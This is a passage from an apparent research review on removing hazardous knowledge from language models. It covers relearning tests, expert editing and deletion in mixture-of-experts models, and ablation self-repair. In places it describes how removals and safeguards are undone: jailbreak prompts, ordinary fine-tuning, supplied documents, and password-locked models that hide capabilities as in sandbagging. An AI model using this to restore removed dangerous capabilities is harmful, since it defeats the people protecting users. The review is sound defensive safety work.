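5. Ask for the same knowledge in other formats and languages, because a deletion may affect only the format that the developer used to find the part.
6. Run a relearning test, which trains the model briefly on the removed subject, and report its size. A tiny test may miss knowledge that is still there, and a huge one may teach the subject from nothing.
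7. Repeat the tests on the exact version that users will get. Further fine-tuning, rounding the weights to a lower precision or adding a search tool can all change what the model is able to do.

An invented example shows how to read the results. The virology test has four options per question, so guessing would score 25%.

| Measurement (invented) | Result |
|---|---|
| Virology score before removal | 80% |
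| Virology score after removal | 30% |
| Virology score after relearning | 65% |
| Virology points lost by ablating a random part of equal size | 10 |
| Points lost in a neighbouring skill, immunology | 3 |

The removal lowers the target score by 50 points, leaving the model only slightly better than guessing. A random ablation lowers it by 10 points, so most of the loss comes from the choice of part. The immunology score falls by only 3 points, so the removal looks selective. But the model regains 35 of the 50 lost points (70%) after relearning, which suggests that the removal mostly made the knowledge harder to reach.

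Confirming this requires the comparison with a never-trained model. If the same training raises that model's score only from 28% to 35%, the training teaches little, so most of the recovered knowledge must have survived the deletion. If the never-trained model also reaches 65%, the training was enough to teach the subject, so the recovery is not evidence that the removal failed.

### Neighbours, controls and formats

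*Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) gives examples of damage that standard tests miss. One unlearned model produced gibberish when asked why a standardized protocol for inactivating viruses matters, a harmless question that the original model answered well. To catch such damage, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reported scores on high-school and college biology separately from scores on 53 subjects outside biology.

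Random controls also matter for judging selectivity. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) removed the seven highest-weighted of the eight experts that OLMoE uses for each token, one layer at a time. The average prediction error rose by 0.431 nats in the last layer, but by less than 0.083 nats in the early and middle layers tested, which corresponds to a fall of less than about 8% in the typical probability of the correct token. Almost any selection of experts in those early and middle layers would look harmless, so a developer who deleted "virology experts" there and found no damage to other subjects would have learned little about whether they were the right experts.

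A good control can also strengthen a positive result. Code and mathematics scores collapsed when Zhou and colleagues zeroed the most important neurons, but stayed within five points of the original scores when they zeroed the same number of neurons chosen by a different method.

Never-trained models are expensive to produce. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, and filtered text about biological threats out of the data for some of them. Filtering is also imperfect. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-2 was trained on English documents containing occasional scraps of French, and researchers could elicit basic French from it. A "never-trained" model may therefore have some of the capability, which would make a removal look more effective than it is.

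A test's format can make a model seem to know more or less than it does. On WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so a model with no relevant knowledge could appear to have kept some. The researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

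The opposite error is to treat a low score on one kind of prompt as proof of removal. In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) trained four models to forget 40,000 harmful examples while keeping their medical skills. The models gave no harmful answers to the plain test questions, but did so 21–42% of the time when the same questions were put inside unfamiliar jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around restrictions.

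Question-and-answer tests may also miss knowledge that remains in a deployed system. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in agents, points out that weight-editing methods assume these tests are enough to reveal leftover knowledge. For models that write out their reasoning, *REDaCT* (2026) requires the forgotten information to be absent from both the reasoning and the final answer.

### Information left in the weights

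Early relearning tests did not show whether a model that recovered knowledge after a few hundred training steps had kept it or learned it again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, addressed this by using facts that cannot be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They made a model unlearn all the facts, retrained it on 628 of them and tested it on 157 others. The retraining could not have taught the model those 157 facts, so any it recovered must have remained in its weights.

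Their definition of removal is strict. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the weights after training and $U$ the unlearning process. The information is gone only if

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 and the training data had reflected that, a model that had truly lost the date would end up with weights that were not predictably different.

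Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

The study applied three unlearning methods, mainly to Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and limited the drop in accuracy on knowledge meant to be kept to 5%. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. On one dataset, even when one method was made so strong that accuracy on the knowledge meant to be kept fell to 25%, retraining still brought back much of the forgotten knowledge.

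The recovery rate counts points the model gets by guessing, so it differs from the 70% in the invented example. If the original model scored 80% after retraining, the rate in that example would be 65/80, or 81%. Even a perfect removal would give 25/80, or 31%, from guessing alone.

They also fine-tuned a model on invented people's birth years and then made it forget those years. With two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%. A model that had never learned the birth years reached up to 31% accuracy after the same retraining, so these two methods had removed nearly all of the information. Tests on facts that a developer has just added to a model can therefore make an unlearning method look much better than it would on pretrained knowledge.

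The design works for separate facts but not for a skill such as programming, which a developer cannot split into independent pieces. It could also miss facts that are each hidden in a different way.

### How hard to try

Studies of hidden capabilities show why a relearning test is necessary. Researchers train "password-locked" models to answer correctly when the prompt contains a password and badly when it doesn't. Without the password, such a model scores as if it lacked the capability. According to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), the most widely used way to expose the capability is fine-tuning on correct answers, and a small number of these answers is enough.

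Relearning tests vary so much in size that "robust to relearning" means little unless the size of the test is given. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) reports that its method held up after training on 5 or 15 examples. O'Brien and colleagues trained for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats, and their filtered models substantially resisted relearning. They also note that several hundred steps or fewer can consistently undo earlier safeguards. A method that passes the smaller test might therefore fail within the first few percent of the larger one.

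The comparison model matters as much as the size. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) fine-tuned unlearned models on a tenth of the forget set and compared them throughout with a model trained only on the retained data. One version of its method stayed close to that model. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) found that, on a dataset about fictional authors, its method resisted relearning better than common alternatives but less well than retraining without the data.

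Even harmless training data can restore a capability. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models on Wikipedia text, circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful text, quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the hazardous material didn't change. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that sentence form can matter more than topic. Training on questions phrased like the forgotten ones but about different people brought the forgotten answers back, while training on the same people in a different format did not. A customer could undo a removal by accident, so a relearning test should include ordinary fine-tuning data as well as data about the target.

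### Identical answers from different weights

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that behaves like one never trained on a capability has lost that capability. They trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a comparison model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on both languages until the two models' outputs were nearly indistinguishable.

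When trained on Korean for up to 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model. A third model, which started from random weights and had learned to copy the same outputs, learned Korean at about the same rate as the English-only model. The pattern was the same when the skills to keep were addition and subtraction and the skills to remove were multiplication and division. Learning to copy the right answers had not erased what was in the old weights, and a test of outputs alone could not have detected the difference.

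Distillation, which means training a new model to copy an existing one, may make a removal last. Developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. Lee and colleagues applied ordinary unlearning to a model and distilled the result into a fresh one. The new model kept the wanted skills and relearned the unwanted ones much more slowly than the model it copied, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Distillation worked less well when the initial unlearning was poorer. In arithmetic, it was less effective after an unlearning method that left 62% accuracy on wanted problems and 6.8% on unwanted ones than after one that left 80% and 1.3%.

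Distilling into a fresh model costs a great deal of computing power. A cheaper version damages the unlearned weights and then repairs them by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to discard. Raising $\alpha$ made relearning slower, but the repair required more compute. At its strongest, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the compute and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

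The results were weaker for removing hazardous knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, an existing model. Relearning slowed, but general knowledge scores fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they distilled on too little text, equal to 0.015% of the original training corpus.

None of this requires the model to have modules. A developer could also delete a module and then distil the remaining model. This might make a selective deletion durable, but Lee and colleagues did not test that combination.

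### Self-repair

Ablation itself can mislead because of the backups mentioned earlier. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that after one attention layer was ablated, another made up for part of the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect with single attention heads in several families of models. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token. If ablating the head lowers that score by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that the amount of compensation varied widely from token to token, and that ablation sometimes improved the prediction.

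Ablating an important part of a network can have little effect if other parts compensate. In sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three heads in GPT-2 small help supply "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that ablating all three changes the model's preference for the right name, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Ablating those eight as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

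The name "self-repair" suggests that the backups switch on when something breaks. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that they were active all along. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a token's score and a later one, responding to it, subtracts 0.7. Removing the early component also removes the reason for the subtraction, so the score drops by only 0.3. The paper describes a later component's contribution as

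$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the signal from the earlier part (1 when intact, 0 when removed), "own" is the contribution that doesn't depend on that signal, and $\gamma$ is negative for components that oppose it. In four models, 68 of the 81 components tested had a reliable $\gamma$, and 52 of those opposed the signal. The main evidence comes from one task, judging statements true or false, so the explanation may not cover every case.

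Ablation can also exaggerate a part's importance. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on true statements and 4 on false ones. Setting it to the midpoint, 5, would remove the distinction. Setting it to 0 moves it five times as far below the midpoint as a false statement does, to a value that later layers may never have received. Rushing and Nanda warn that models can behave erratically under such conditions. A large drop in performance may then reflect disruption in later layers, even though the knowledge is stored elsewhere.

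A developer can guard against the first error by ablating suspected backups together with the main part, and against the second by also trying an average activation in place of zero. Closely matched controls also help. *Conditional Co-Ablation* compared the three heads it studied with 16 other sets of three, chosen from 5,000 random sets as the closest matches in depth and effects on the output. Its method ranked a true backup above another head 94% of the time when the original three heads were removed, but only 40% of the time, no better than chance, when the matched sets were removed, so the backups were specific to the original three.

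### Knowledge with two uses

No test can separate a capability from knowledge that a wanted capability also needs. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that must not know about tigers. The model understands a tiger as a big, striped cat. Even if it forgets tigers completely, it still needs "big" and "striped" to understand zebras, so anyone can describe a tiger to it in those terms. Removing "striped" would damage what it knows about zebras.

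Legitimate and hazardous virology share some knowledge, including how viruses enter cells and how laboratories grow them. O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genetics out of their tests of the biology the models were meant to retain, because the questions overlapped too much with the hazardous ones. This was reasonable for measuring side effects on the rest of biology, but it doesn't show how much legitimate virology the filtered models lost. Testing can measure that loss, but the developer still has to decide whether it is acceptable.

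Sasaki and colleagues avoid having to list hazards by making the model forget everything except one chosen domain, such as medicine. Harmful answers fell to between 0% and 1%, even with jailbreak prompts. The method suits a specialized medical assistant but not a general-purpose model, and it cannot separate dangerous medical knowledge from useful.

### Knowledge that a model can work out again

A model may also infer a removed fact from others it still knows. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, give the example of a model that forgets that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings but still knows that Arthur and Molly are the parents of both. They search for such chains of facts and remove a minimal set that breaks every chain they find. In this case, the model would only need to forget who Ron's parents are and could still know who Ginny's are. But the search may miss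 some chains, and each extra fact removed is a loss to legitimate users. For a subject as connected as biology, the list of facts to remove could become very long.

Documents can restore knowledge more directly. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and gave the models a scientific abstract containing the answer to each one. The filtered models did well with the abstracts, although they lacked the knowledge themselves. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstracts, but no defence withstood fine-tuning and documents together. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) treats blocking the use of documents as a harmful side effect of unlearning when a user has a good reason to supply the information.

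Shumailov and colleagues conclude that even perfect unlearning is not enough and that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs. Others think removal is still worthwhile. O'Brien and colleagues note that if a search tool can find the dangerous information, a person could usually find it too, so the model adds less. Roland and colleagues argue that having a model process large amounts of virology text takes more resources than letting it answer from memory, and gives the developer of a closed model a chance to notice.

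How useful that delay is depends on how well models reason and who controls them. The developer of a closed model can watch for users who supply virology papers, but nobody can do so once the weights are public. A developer planning a public release should therefore test the model both with and without relevant documents, and repeat the test as tools for searching and reasoning improve.

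## Unlearning through selected experts

Experts in standard MoE models hold knowledge of more than one subject, so deleting the experts that a model uses for one subject would also remove some of its knowledge of others. A developer can instead keep the experts and change their weights until the model loses the unwanted knowledge. This takes four steps.

1. Run the forget set through the model and record which experts process it.
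2. Restrict unlearning to the most active of these experts.
3. Hold the routing steady while the experts change.
4. Test what the model has lost, what it has kept, and whether the lost knowledge comes back.

Three methods published since 2024, called SEUF, GRIP and TRACE, each concentrate on a different part of this procedure. They can use any of the standard unlearning objectives, most of which combine a loss on the forget set $D_f$ with a loss on the retain set $D_r$:

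$$\mathcal{L} = \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda \, \ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much the retain set counts. Four objectives are common.

- Gradient ascent changes the weights to make the model worse at predicting the forget set, with no retain loss in its plain form.
- Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set.
- Preference-based unlearning (NPO) treats the forget set as a bad answer and pushes its probability below what the original model gave it, with a force that fades as the probability falls.
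- Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the hidden states for forget-set text towards a random direction and keeps those for retain-set text close to the original.

### How expert selection shifts

In *SEUF*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied these four objectives to two MoE models, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and to two dense models. They aimed to remove hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, which they measured with the WMDP-Cyber questions, and they measured general knowledge with MMLU. For a given amount of forgetting, the MoE models mostly lost more general knowledge than the dense models.

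On Qwen1.5-MoE, gradient ascent cut target accuracy from 42% to 30% and general accuracy from 60% to 34%. Both tests have four options per question, so guessing scores 25%. The model lost 73% of its above-chance accuracy on the target test and 74% on the general test, so the unlearning was not selective.

Zhuang and colleagues blame expert selection shift, a change in which experts the router chooses, caused by unlearning. It develops as follows.

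1. Before unlearning, the router sends text about the target to a few experts that it favours for such text.
2. The forget loss falls if those experts lose their knowledge, but it also falls if the router sends the text to experts that handle it badly. Gradient descent does both. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GRIP*, observed larger gradients for the router than for the experts, which favours rerouting.
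3. The target text now reaches other experts. Unlearning damages their weights, although they held little of the target knowledge.
4. The original experts receive less of the target text, so unlearning changes them less and their knowledge can survive.

The target score drops whether the model has lost the knowledge or merely stopped reaching it.

Freezing the router's weights does not prevent the shift, because the router calculates its scores from the hidden state, and unlearning changes the hidden state by changing experts in earlier layers. Suppose a frozen router uses the first number in the hidden state as the score for expert A and the second as the score for expert B. A token with the hidden state $(0.6, 0.5)$ goes to A. If changes in an earlier layer turn the state into $(0.5, 0.6)$, the same router sends the token to B.

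Zhu and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses eight experts per token in each layer. On text from the retain set, they measured routing stability, the Jaccard similarity between the experts the router chose before and after unlearning. With RMU, routing stability was 0.43 when the router could change and 0.57 when they froze its weights. These values correspond to keeping roughly five and six of the eight experts, respectively. Freezing the router did not improve general accuracy, which was 32% with the frozen router and 35% when the router could change.

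### SEUF: editing a single expert

In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Zhuang and colleagues found that about 6 to 9 of the 64 experts in each layer received most of the tokens from the forget set. Every token uses six experts, so this is close to the narrowest routing possible. SEUF (Selected-Expert Unlearning Framework) uses this concentration to choose what to edit. It scores expert $i$ by its average routing probability on the forget set:

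$$s_i = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{d \in D} \bar g_i(d)$$

$D$ is a collection of $|D|$ texts from the forget set, and $\bar g_i(d)$ is the probability the router assigns to expert $i$, averaged over the tokens of text $d$, counting it as zero for tokens where the router does not choose that expert. If the router chooses an expert for half the tokens and assigns it a probability of 0.3 each time, the expert scores 0.15. The ranking does not need much text, since the top six experts per layer in a 100,000-token sample overlapped by 94% with the top six for the full forget set.

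SEUF then edits only the highest-scoring expert in the whole model, along with the router weights for that expert. This is about 0.06% of the parameters. To keep the router choosing the expert, SEUF adds an anchor loss in the expert's layer:

$$L_{\text{anchor}} = \sum_i (g_i - a_i)^2$$

where $a_i$ is 1 for the chosen expert and 0 for the others. With four experts, probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.5 if the first expert is the target. If unlearning swaps the first and last probabilities, the loss rises to 1.1, so training resists the swap.

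On Qwen1.5-MoE, SEUF preserved much more general knowledge with every objective, at a similar or lower target accuracy.

| Objective | Target accuracy, alone | Target accuracy, with SEUF | MMLU, alone | MMLU, with SEUF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 41.9% | – | 59.8% | – |
| Gradient ascent | 29.5% | 29.9% | 33.9% | 50.1% |
| Gradient difference | 29.6% | 24.5% | 29.7% | 53.0% |
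| NPO | 34.5% | 32.0% | 46.1% | 54.7% |
| RMU | 26.1% | 25.4% | 35.6% | 53.5% |

It is less clear that SEUF works for the reason Zhuang and colleagues give. They repeated the RMU experiment with a randomly chosen expert. On Qwen1.5-MoE, target accuracy stayed at 35.1%, so the choice of expert mattered. But on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, editing a random expert lowered target accuracy to 27.2%, slightly below SEUF's 28.6%, although MMLU was also lower (51.8% versus 54.2%). The anchor loss made little difference in a test on DeepSeek-V2-Lite with facts about famous people. Removing it lowered MMLU by only half a point, and unlearning worked equally well. Each of these results comes from a single run. Much of SEUF's advantage may come from changing very few weights.

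Editing one expert in one layer also seems unlikely to erase knowledge that many experts in other layers help to process. The edited expert may instead disrupt the hidden state whenever target text passes through it, so that later layers cannot use the knowledge they still store. This would explain why editing a random expert sometimes works as well as editing the selected one.

Editing more experts did more damage to general knowledge. Zhuang and colleagues ran gradient ascent on DeepSeek-V2-Lite until its accuracy on the unlearning target fell to about 25%. Its MMLU score was 51% after they edited one expert, 47% after six in the same layer, and 26% after six in different layers.

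### GRIP: constraining the router

Zhu and colleagues object that the targeted knowledge is spread over all the experts that originally processed it, so erasing it from one expert leaves it in the others. Their method, GRIP (Geometric Routing Invariance Preservation), lets unlearning change every expert but restricts changes to the router.

The router's score for expert $j$ is the product of a row of router weights and the hidden state $x$. Let $u_j$ be the change that unlearning proposes to make to that row. For every token in the retain set, GRIP requires

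$$u_j \cdot x = 0 \;\text{ if the token used expert } j, \qquad u_j \cdot x \le \tau \;\text{ if it did not,}$$

where $\tau$ is the amount by which expert $j$'s score fell short of the lowest score among the chosen experts. The scores of chosen experts therefore stay the same, and other scores can move as long as no new expert enters the selection.

Suppose the retain-set tokens that use expert $j$ all have the hidden state $(1, 0)$, and the proposed unlearning update is $(0.3, 0.5)$. This would raise the expert's score on those tokens by 0.3. GRIP removes the part that affects these tokens and applies only $(0, 0.5)$. The expert's score on a virology token with the hidden state $(0.6, 0.8)$ would still rise by 0.4. The constraint directly protects the routing of ordinary text, but it limits the rerouting of the forget set only to the extent that forget-set tokens have hidden states similar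 to those of ordinary text.

Enforcing these conditions on the whole retain set would take too much computation, so GRIP has two approximate versions. One enforces the conditions on each batch during unlearning. The other unlearns without constraints, then adjusts each router once so that its scores on retain-set text are as close as possible to the originals.

Routing stability on WMDP-Cyber rose from 0.21–0.45 to at least 0.94 across four objectives. At 0.21, the router kept roughly three of the eight experts it had previously chosen for ordinary text. The table shows the results with RMU on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which scored about 70% on MMLU before unlearning.

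| Treatment of the router | Target accuracy | MMLU | Routing stability | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 26% | 35% | 0.43 | 1.0× |
| Frozen weights | 26% | 32% | 0.57 | 1.0× |
| Constraint on forget-set text only | 26% | 41% | 0.51 | 1.31× |
| No change to any score on retain-set text | 38% | 68% | 0.96 | 1.67× |
| GRIP during unlearning | 24% | 65% | 0.96 | 1.71× |
| GRIP after unlearning | 28% | 66% | 0.99 | 1.21× |

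Holding the routing of forget-set text steady raised MMLU only from 35% to 41%, compared with 65% when GRIP protected the routing of ordinary text. The larger problem seems to be that ordinary text no longer reaches the right experts. If most of the damage came from forget-set text being routed to unrelated experts, as Zhuang and colleagues propose, holding its routing steady should have prevented most of it.

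With GRIP, recovery of knowledge from bypassed experts also fell from 11% to 3%, compared with 8% for SEUF. To find out why, Zhu and colleagues separately varied how they treated the router and how many experts they edited.

| Treatment of the router | Experts edited | MMLU | Knowledge recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEUF's penalty | One | 58% | 8% |
| SEUF's penalty | All | 47% | 7% |
| GRIP's constraint | One | 60% | 7% |
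| GRIP's constraint | All | 65% | 3% |

Editing all the experts reduced recovery substantially only when GRIP also constrained the router. This supports the objection to editing a single expert, although the differences are only a few points. A recovery of 3% does not prove that the knowledge is gone, because the experts may still hold knowledge that the altered layers around them can no longer use. Further training could make it usable again.

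### TRACE: protecting the experts under attack

An expert can also suffer when routing stays perfectly stable. The retain loss protects an expert only when retain-set tokens pass through it, and the experts that a narrow topic uses most may see little other text. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, show this by splitting the gradient that reaches expert $e$ under gradient difference:

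$$\nabla_e \mathcal{L} = -\,p_e^f \, \bar g_e^f + \lambda \, p_e^r \, \bar g_e^r$$

Here $p_e^f$ and $p_e^r$ are the shares of forget-set and retain-set tokens that use the expert, and $\bar g_e^f$ and $\bar g_e^r$ are the average gradients from those tokens. Suppose an expert processes 40% of the forget set and 2% of the retain set. If the average gradients are equally large and $\lambda = 1$, the forget term is 20 times as large as the retain term. Raising $\lambda$ to 20 would balance the terms for this expert. But for an expert that processes 10% of each set, the retain term would then be 20 times as large as the forget term.

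Their method, TRACE (Targeted Routing-Aware Calibration of Experts), therefore adjusts the balance by giving more weight to particular retain-set tokens.

1. It measures how often each expert processes the forget set and selects the unusually active ones. The threshold is the third quartile plus 1.5 times the distance between the first and third quartiles. If these quartiles are 5% and 13%, TRACE selects experts that process at least 25% of the tokens.
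2. It gives extra weight to retain-set tokens that use the selected experts, aiming to make each expert's weighted share of the retain set match its share of the forget set. No token gets less weight than before.
3. It changes only the selected experts.

Xie and colleagues tested TRACE on the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP, using Wikipedia text as the retain set. They also tested ESFT, which selects several experts in every layer but does not reweight the retain set. Target accuracy below is averaged over both parts.

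| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE: target | Qwen1.5-MoE: MMLU | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: target | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 53.9% | 59.5% | 49.0% | 56.7% |
| Gradient difference | 25.6% | 23.0% | 31.3% | 37.2% |
| SEUF | 26.1% | 49.2% | 28.3% | 45.5% |
| ESFT | 28.3% | 53.2% | 24.9% | 51.0% |
| TRACE, selection only | 26.6% | 57.3% | 24.9% | 53.4% |
| TRACE | 27.1% | 58.2% | 26.4% | 55.4% |

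Target accuracy fell nearly to chance, while MMLU fell by less than two points. Most of the gain over gradient difference came from editing only the selected experts. Reweighting the retain set, the main new idea, raised MMLU by 0.9 points on one model and 2.1 on the other, and target accuracy rose slightly.

Reweighting mattered more in a test that removed the text of the Harry Potter books from Qwen3-30B-A3B and kept information from a fan encyclopedia about them. With selection alone, the score for knowledge of the books fell from 45.8 to 7.4, and the score for the encyclopedia fell from 62.5 to 55.2. With reweighting, the scores were 10.7 and 66.0. The encyclopedia score exceeded the original because the model was trained on that material in the retain set. The forget and retain sets are closely related, as virology and immunology would be, so this result may be more relevant to developers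 who want to keep neighbouring subjects.

TRACE edits several experts and still preserves more general knowledge than SEUF. Zhuang and colleagues found that editing several experts was harmful, but they tested this with plain gradient ascent, which has no retain loss to protect the edited experts. The results of GRIP and TRACE suggest that a developer can safely edit many experts if something limits the side effects.

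The MMLU figures for the different methods are not comparable across papers because the researchers tested the models in different ways. Zhu and colleagues report up to 63% for Qwen1.5-MoE after unlearning, higher than the 60% Zhuang and colleagues report for the original model.

### Recovery after ordinary fine-tuning

These results all describe models immediately after unlearning, but ordinary unlearning of MoE models does not last. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, fine-tuned unlearned models on 250 million tokens of general instructions with the life-science parts removed. RMU had lowered Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 83% to 44%, and fine-tuning brought it back to 78%. Fine-tuning also raised the unlearned models' accuracy from 37% to 82% in Intern-S2 and from 29% to 61% in Gemma 4.

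Cybersecurity knowledge recovered less. In Qwen3.5, accuracy on WMDP-Cyber rose from 28% to 41%, compared with 58% in the original model. WMDP-Cyber has been the main test for SEUF and GRIP, so their results may be weak evidence of how well the methods would remove biological knowledge.

Jin and colleagues did not test SEUF, GRIP or TRACE. These methods might hold up better, particularly if GRIP does force more of the change into the experts that hold the knowledge. But all three leave the edited experts in the model, where further training can change them back. Zhuang and colleagues tested SEUF against prompts that an algorithm had optimized to extract the forgotten answers, and the prompts did not recover them. This result is encouraging for a model that users can only prompt, but it does not show that the weights are safe to release.

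### Deleting experts whole

Deletion has one clear advantage over editing because later training cannot restore deleted weights. But deletion can still be unselective or incomplete.

In *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025) deleted experts from DeepSeek-R1, which has 256 per layer. They ranked the experts separately for mathematics, science and coding, by total routing weight on problems in each subject. For each subject, they deleted the experts that ranked in the top 128 for that subject but not for either of the others.

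| Experts deleted | Mathematics (AIME 2024) | Science (GPQA) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 70.9% | 63.3% |
| Mathematics | 67.3% | 69.2% | 65.3% |
| Science | 79.3% | 59.1% | 61.1% |
| Coding | 78.7% | 71.7% | 55.7% |

Each deletion mainly hurt its own subject, and no other score fell by more than 2.3 points. The deletions were much more selective than the rough estimate for Qwen3 suggested, at least among these three subjects. However, the model kept 83–88% of its original score in the targeted subject. Dong and colleagues had spared every expert that ranked highly for more than one subject, which helps to explain both results. Deleting those experts too would remove more of the target capability but do more damage elsewhere.

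In a different experiment, Dong and colleagues kept the half of the experts that were most important for mathematics, as measured by a score based partly on the size of each expert's output, and deleted the rest. The model still solved 79% of the mathematics problems. Its coding score fell from 63% to 46%, so much of that ability survived the loss of half the experts, even though coding played no part in the selection. Accuracy on a medical exam fell from 93% to 46%, and success at operating a computer system fell from 41% to 3%. Deleting many experts can therefore destroy some capabilities while leaving others largely usable, so a developer would need to test each one.

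Finding the experts was easier. Five coding problems with the model's answers were enough to identify over 90% of the 128 highest-ranked experts, and the rankings from four sets of competition mathematics overlapped by more than 84%. But the type of text mattered. When Dong and colleagues used problems without answers to choose which half of the experts to keep, the mathematics score was 66% instead of 79%. With pretraining text about mathematics, it was 29%.

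Jin and colleagues are more pessimistic about deletion. They looked for the eight experts per layer that a model uses more for hazardous text than for general text. They report that zeroing these would severely damage general capability, but they give no figure. The number of experts alone would not explain such damage, because when they removed eight random experts per layer from a modified Intern-S2, accuracy changed by less than one point on both WMDP-Bio and MMLU. An expert can be unusually active on hazardous text and still be essential for ordinary text.

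Some experts are essential to almost everything a model does. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) found that removing a small number of "super experts" from Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1 caused repetitive output and a loss of reasoning ability. The same experts were super experts on general text, Chinese exams, mathematics and code. A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests may also depend on a few experts, so deleting experts to improve safety could make the model refuse fewer of these requests.

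### Routing and storage

The narrow routing that Zhuang and colleagues found in DeepSeek-V2-Lite is less specific to the topic than it appears. They compared it with perfectly even use of the experts, but Wang, Xu and colleagues reported a "standing committee" of experts in this model that dominates every subject. Some of the 6 to 9 experts that dominate on hazardous text may therefore dominate on all text. Comparing the forget set with other text helps to separate topic-specific experts from those that are active on everything. Xie and colleagues made this comparison and found that many of the experts most active on WMDP text were much less active on Wikipedia text.

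Even when the router prefers an expert specifically for one topic, that preference is only a moderate guide to where the important neurons are. Zhou and colleagues measured how enriched each expert was in neurons exclusive to one kind of text, then correlated this with how strongly the router preferred that expert for the same kind of text. The median correlation was between 0.37 and 0.67, depending on the model. Part of the correlation is built into their measure, because a neuron scores higher if its expert receives more tokens. After they corrected for the number of tokens, the correlations fell to between 0.16 and 0.38.

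Changing the routing can also change a model's answers without changing its experts. In one test on Qwen1.5-MoE, Zhuang and colleagues applied gradient ascent only to the routers, leaving every expert's weights unchanged. Target accuracy fell to 25%, the level of guessing. MMLU accuracy fell to 30%, which made the model nearly useless, but retraining the routers might have restored both target and MMLU accuracy.

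A narrow routing pattern is good evidence of which experts the model currently uses for a subject, and a sensible way to choose candidates for editing or deletion. It gives no information about experts that the router rarely chooses for that subject, which may hold copies of the knowledge, or about the attention weights and shared experts. A developer would have to delete the favoured experts and run a relearning test to find out whether they held the knowledge.

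## Locating and deleting capabilities in dense networks

A dense network has no experts to switch off and no router whose choices show which parts of the network are used for a given subject. To delete a capability, a developer first has to find it, perhaps as a set of attention heads, neurons, single weights or directions. Developers usually run a localization method and then change whatever it identifies. This assumes that a capability can be removed by making changes where the method finds it.

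### Where a fact is and where to edit it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption on single facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They located each fact with causal tracing.

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save its internal activity. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.92.
2. Add random noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
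3. Run the noisy prompt again, but restore the saved activity at one token in a few neighbouring layers.
4. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, those layers carried information about the fact.

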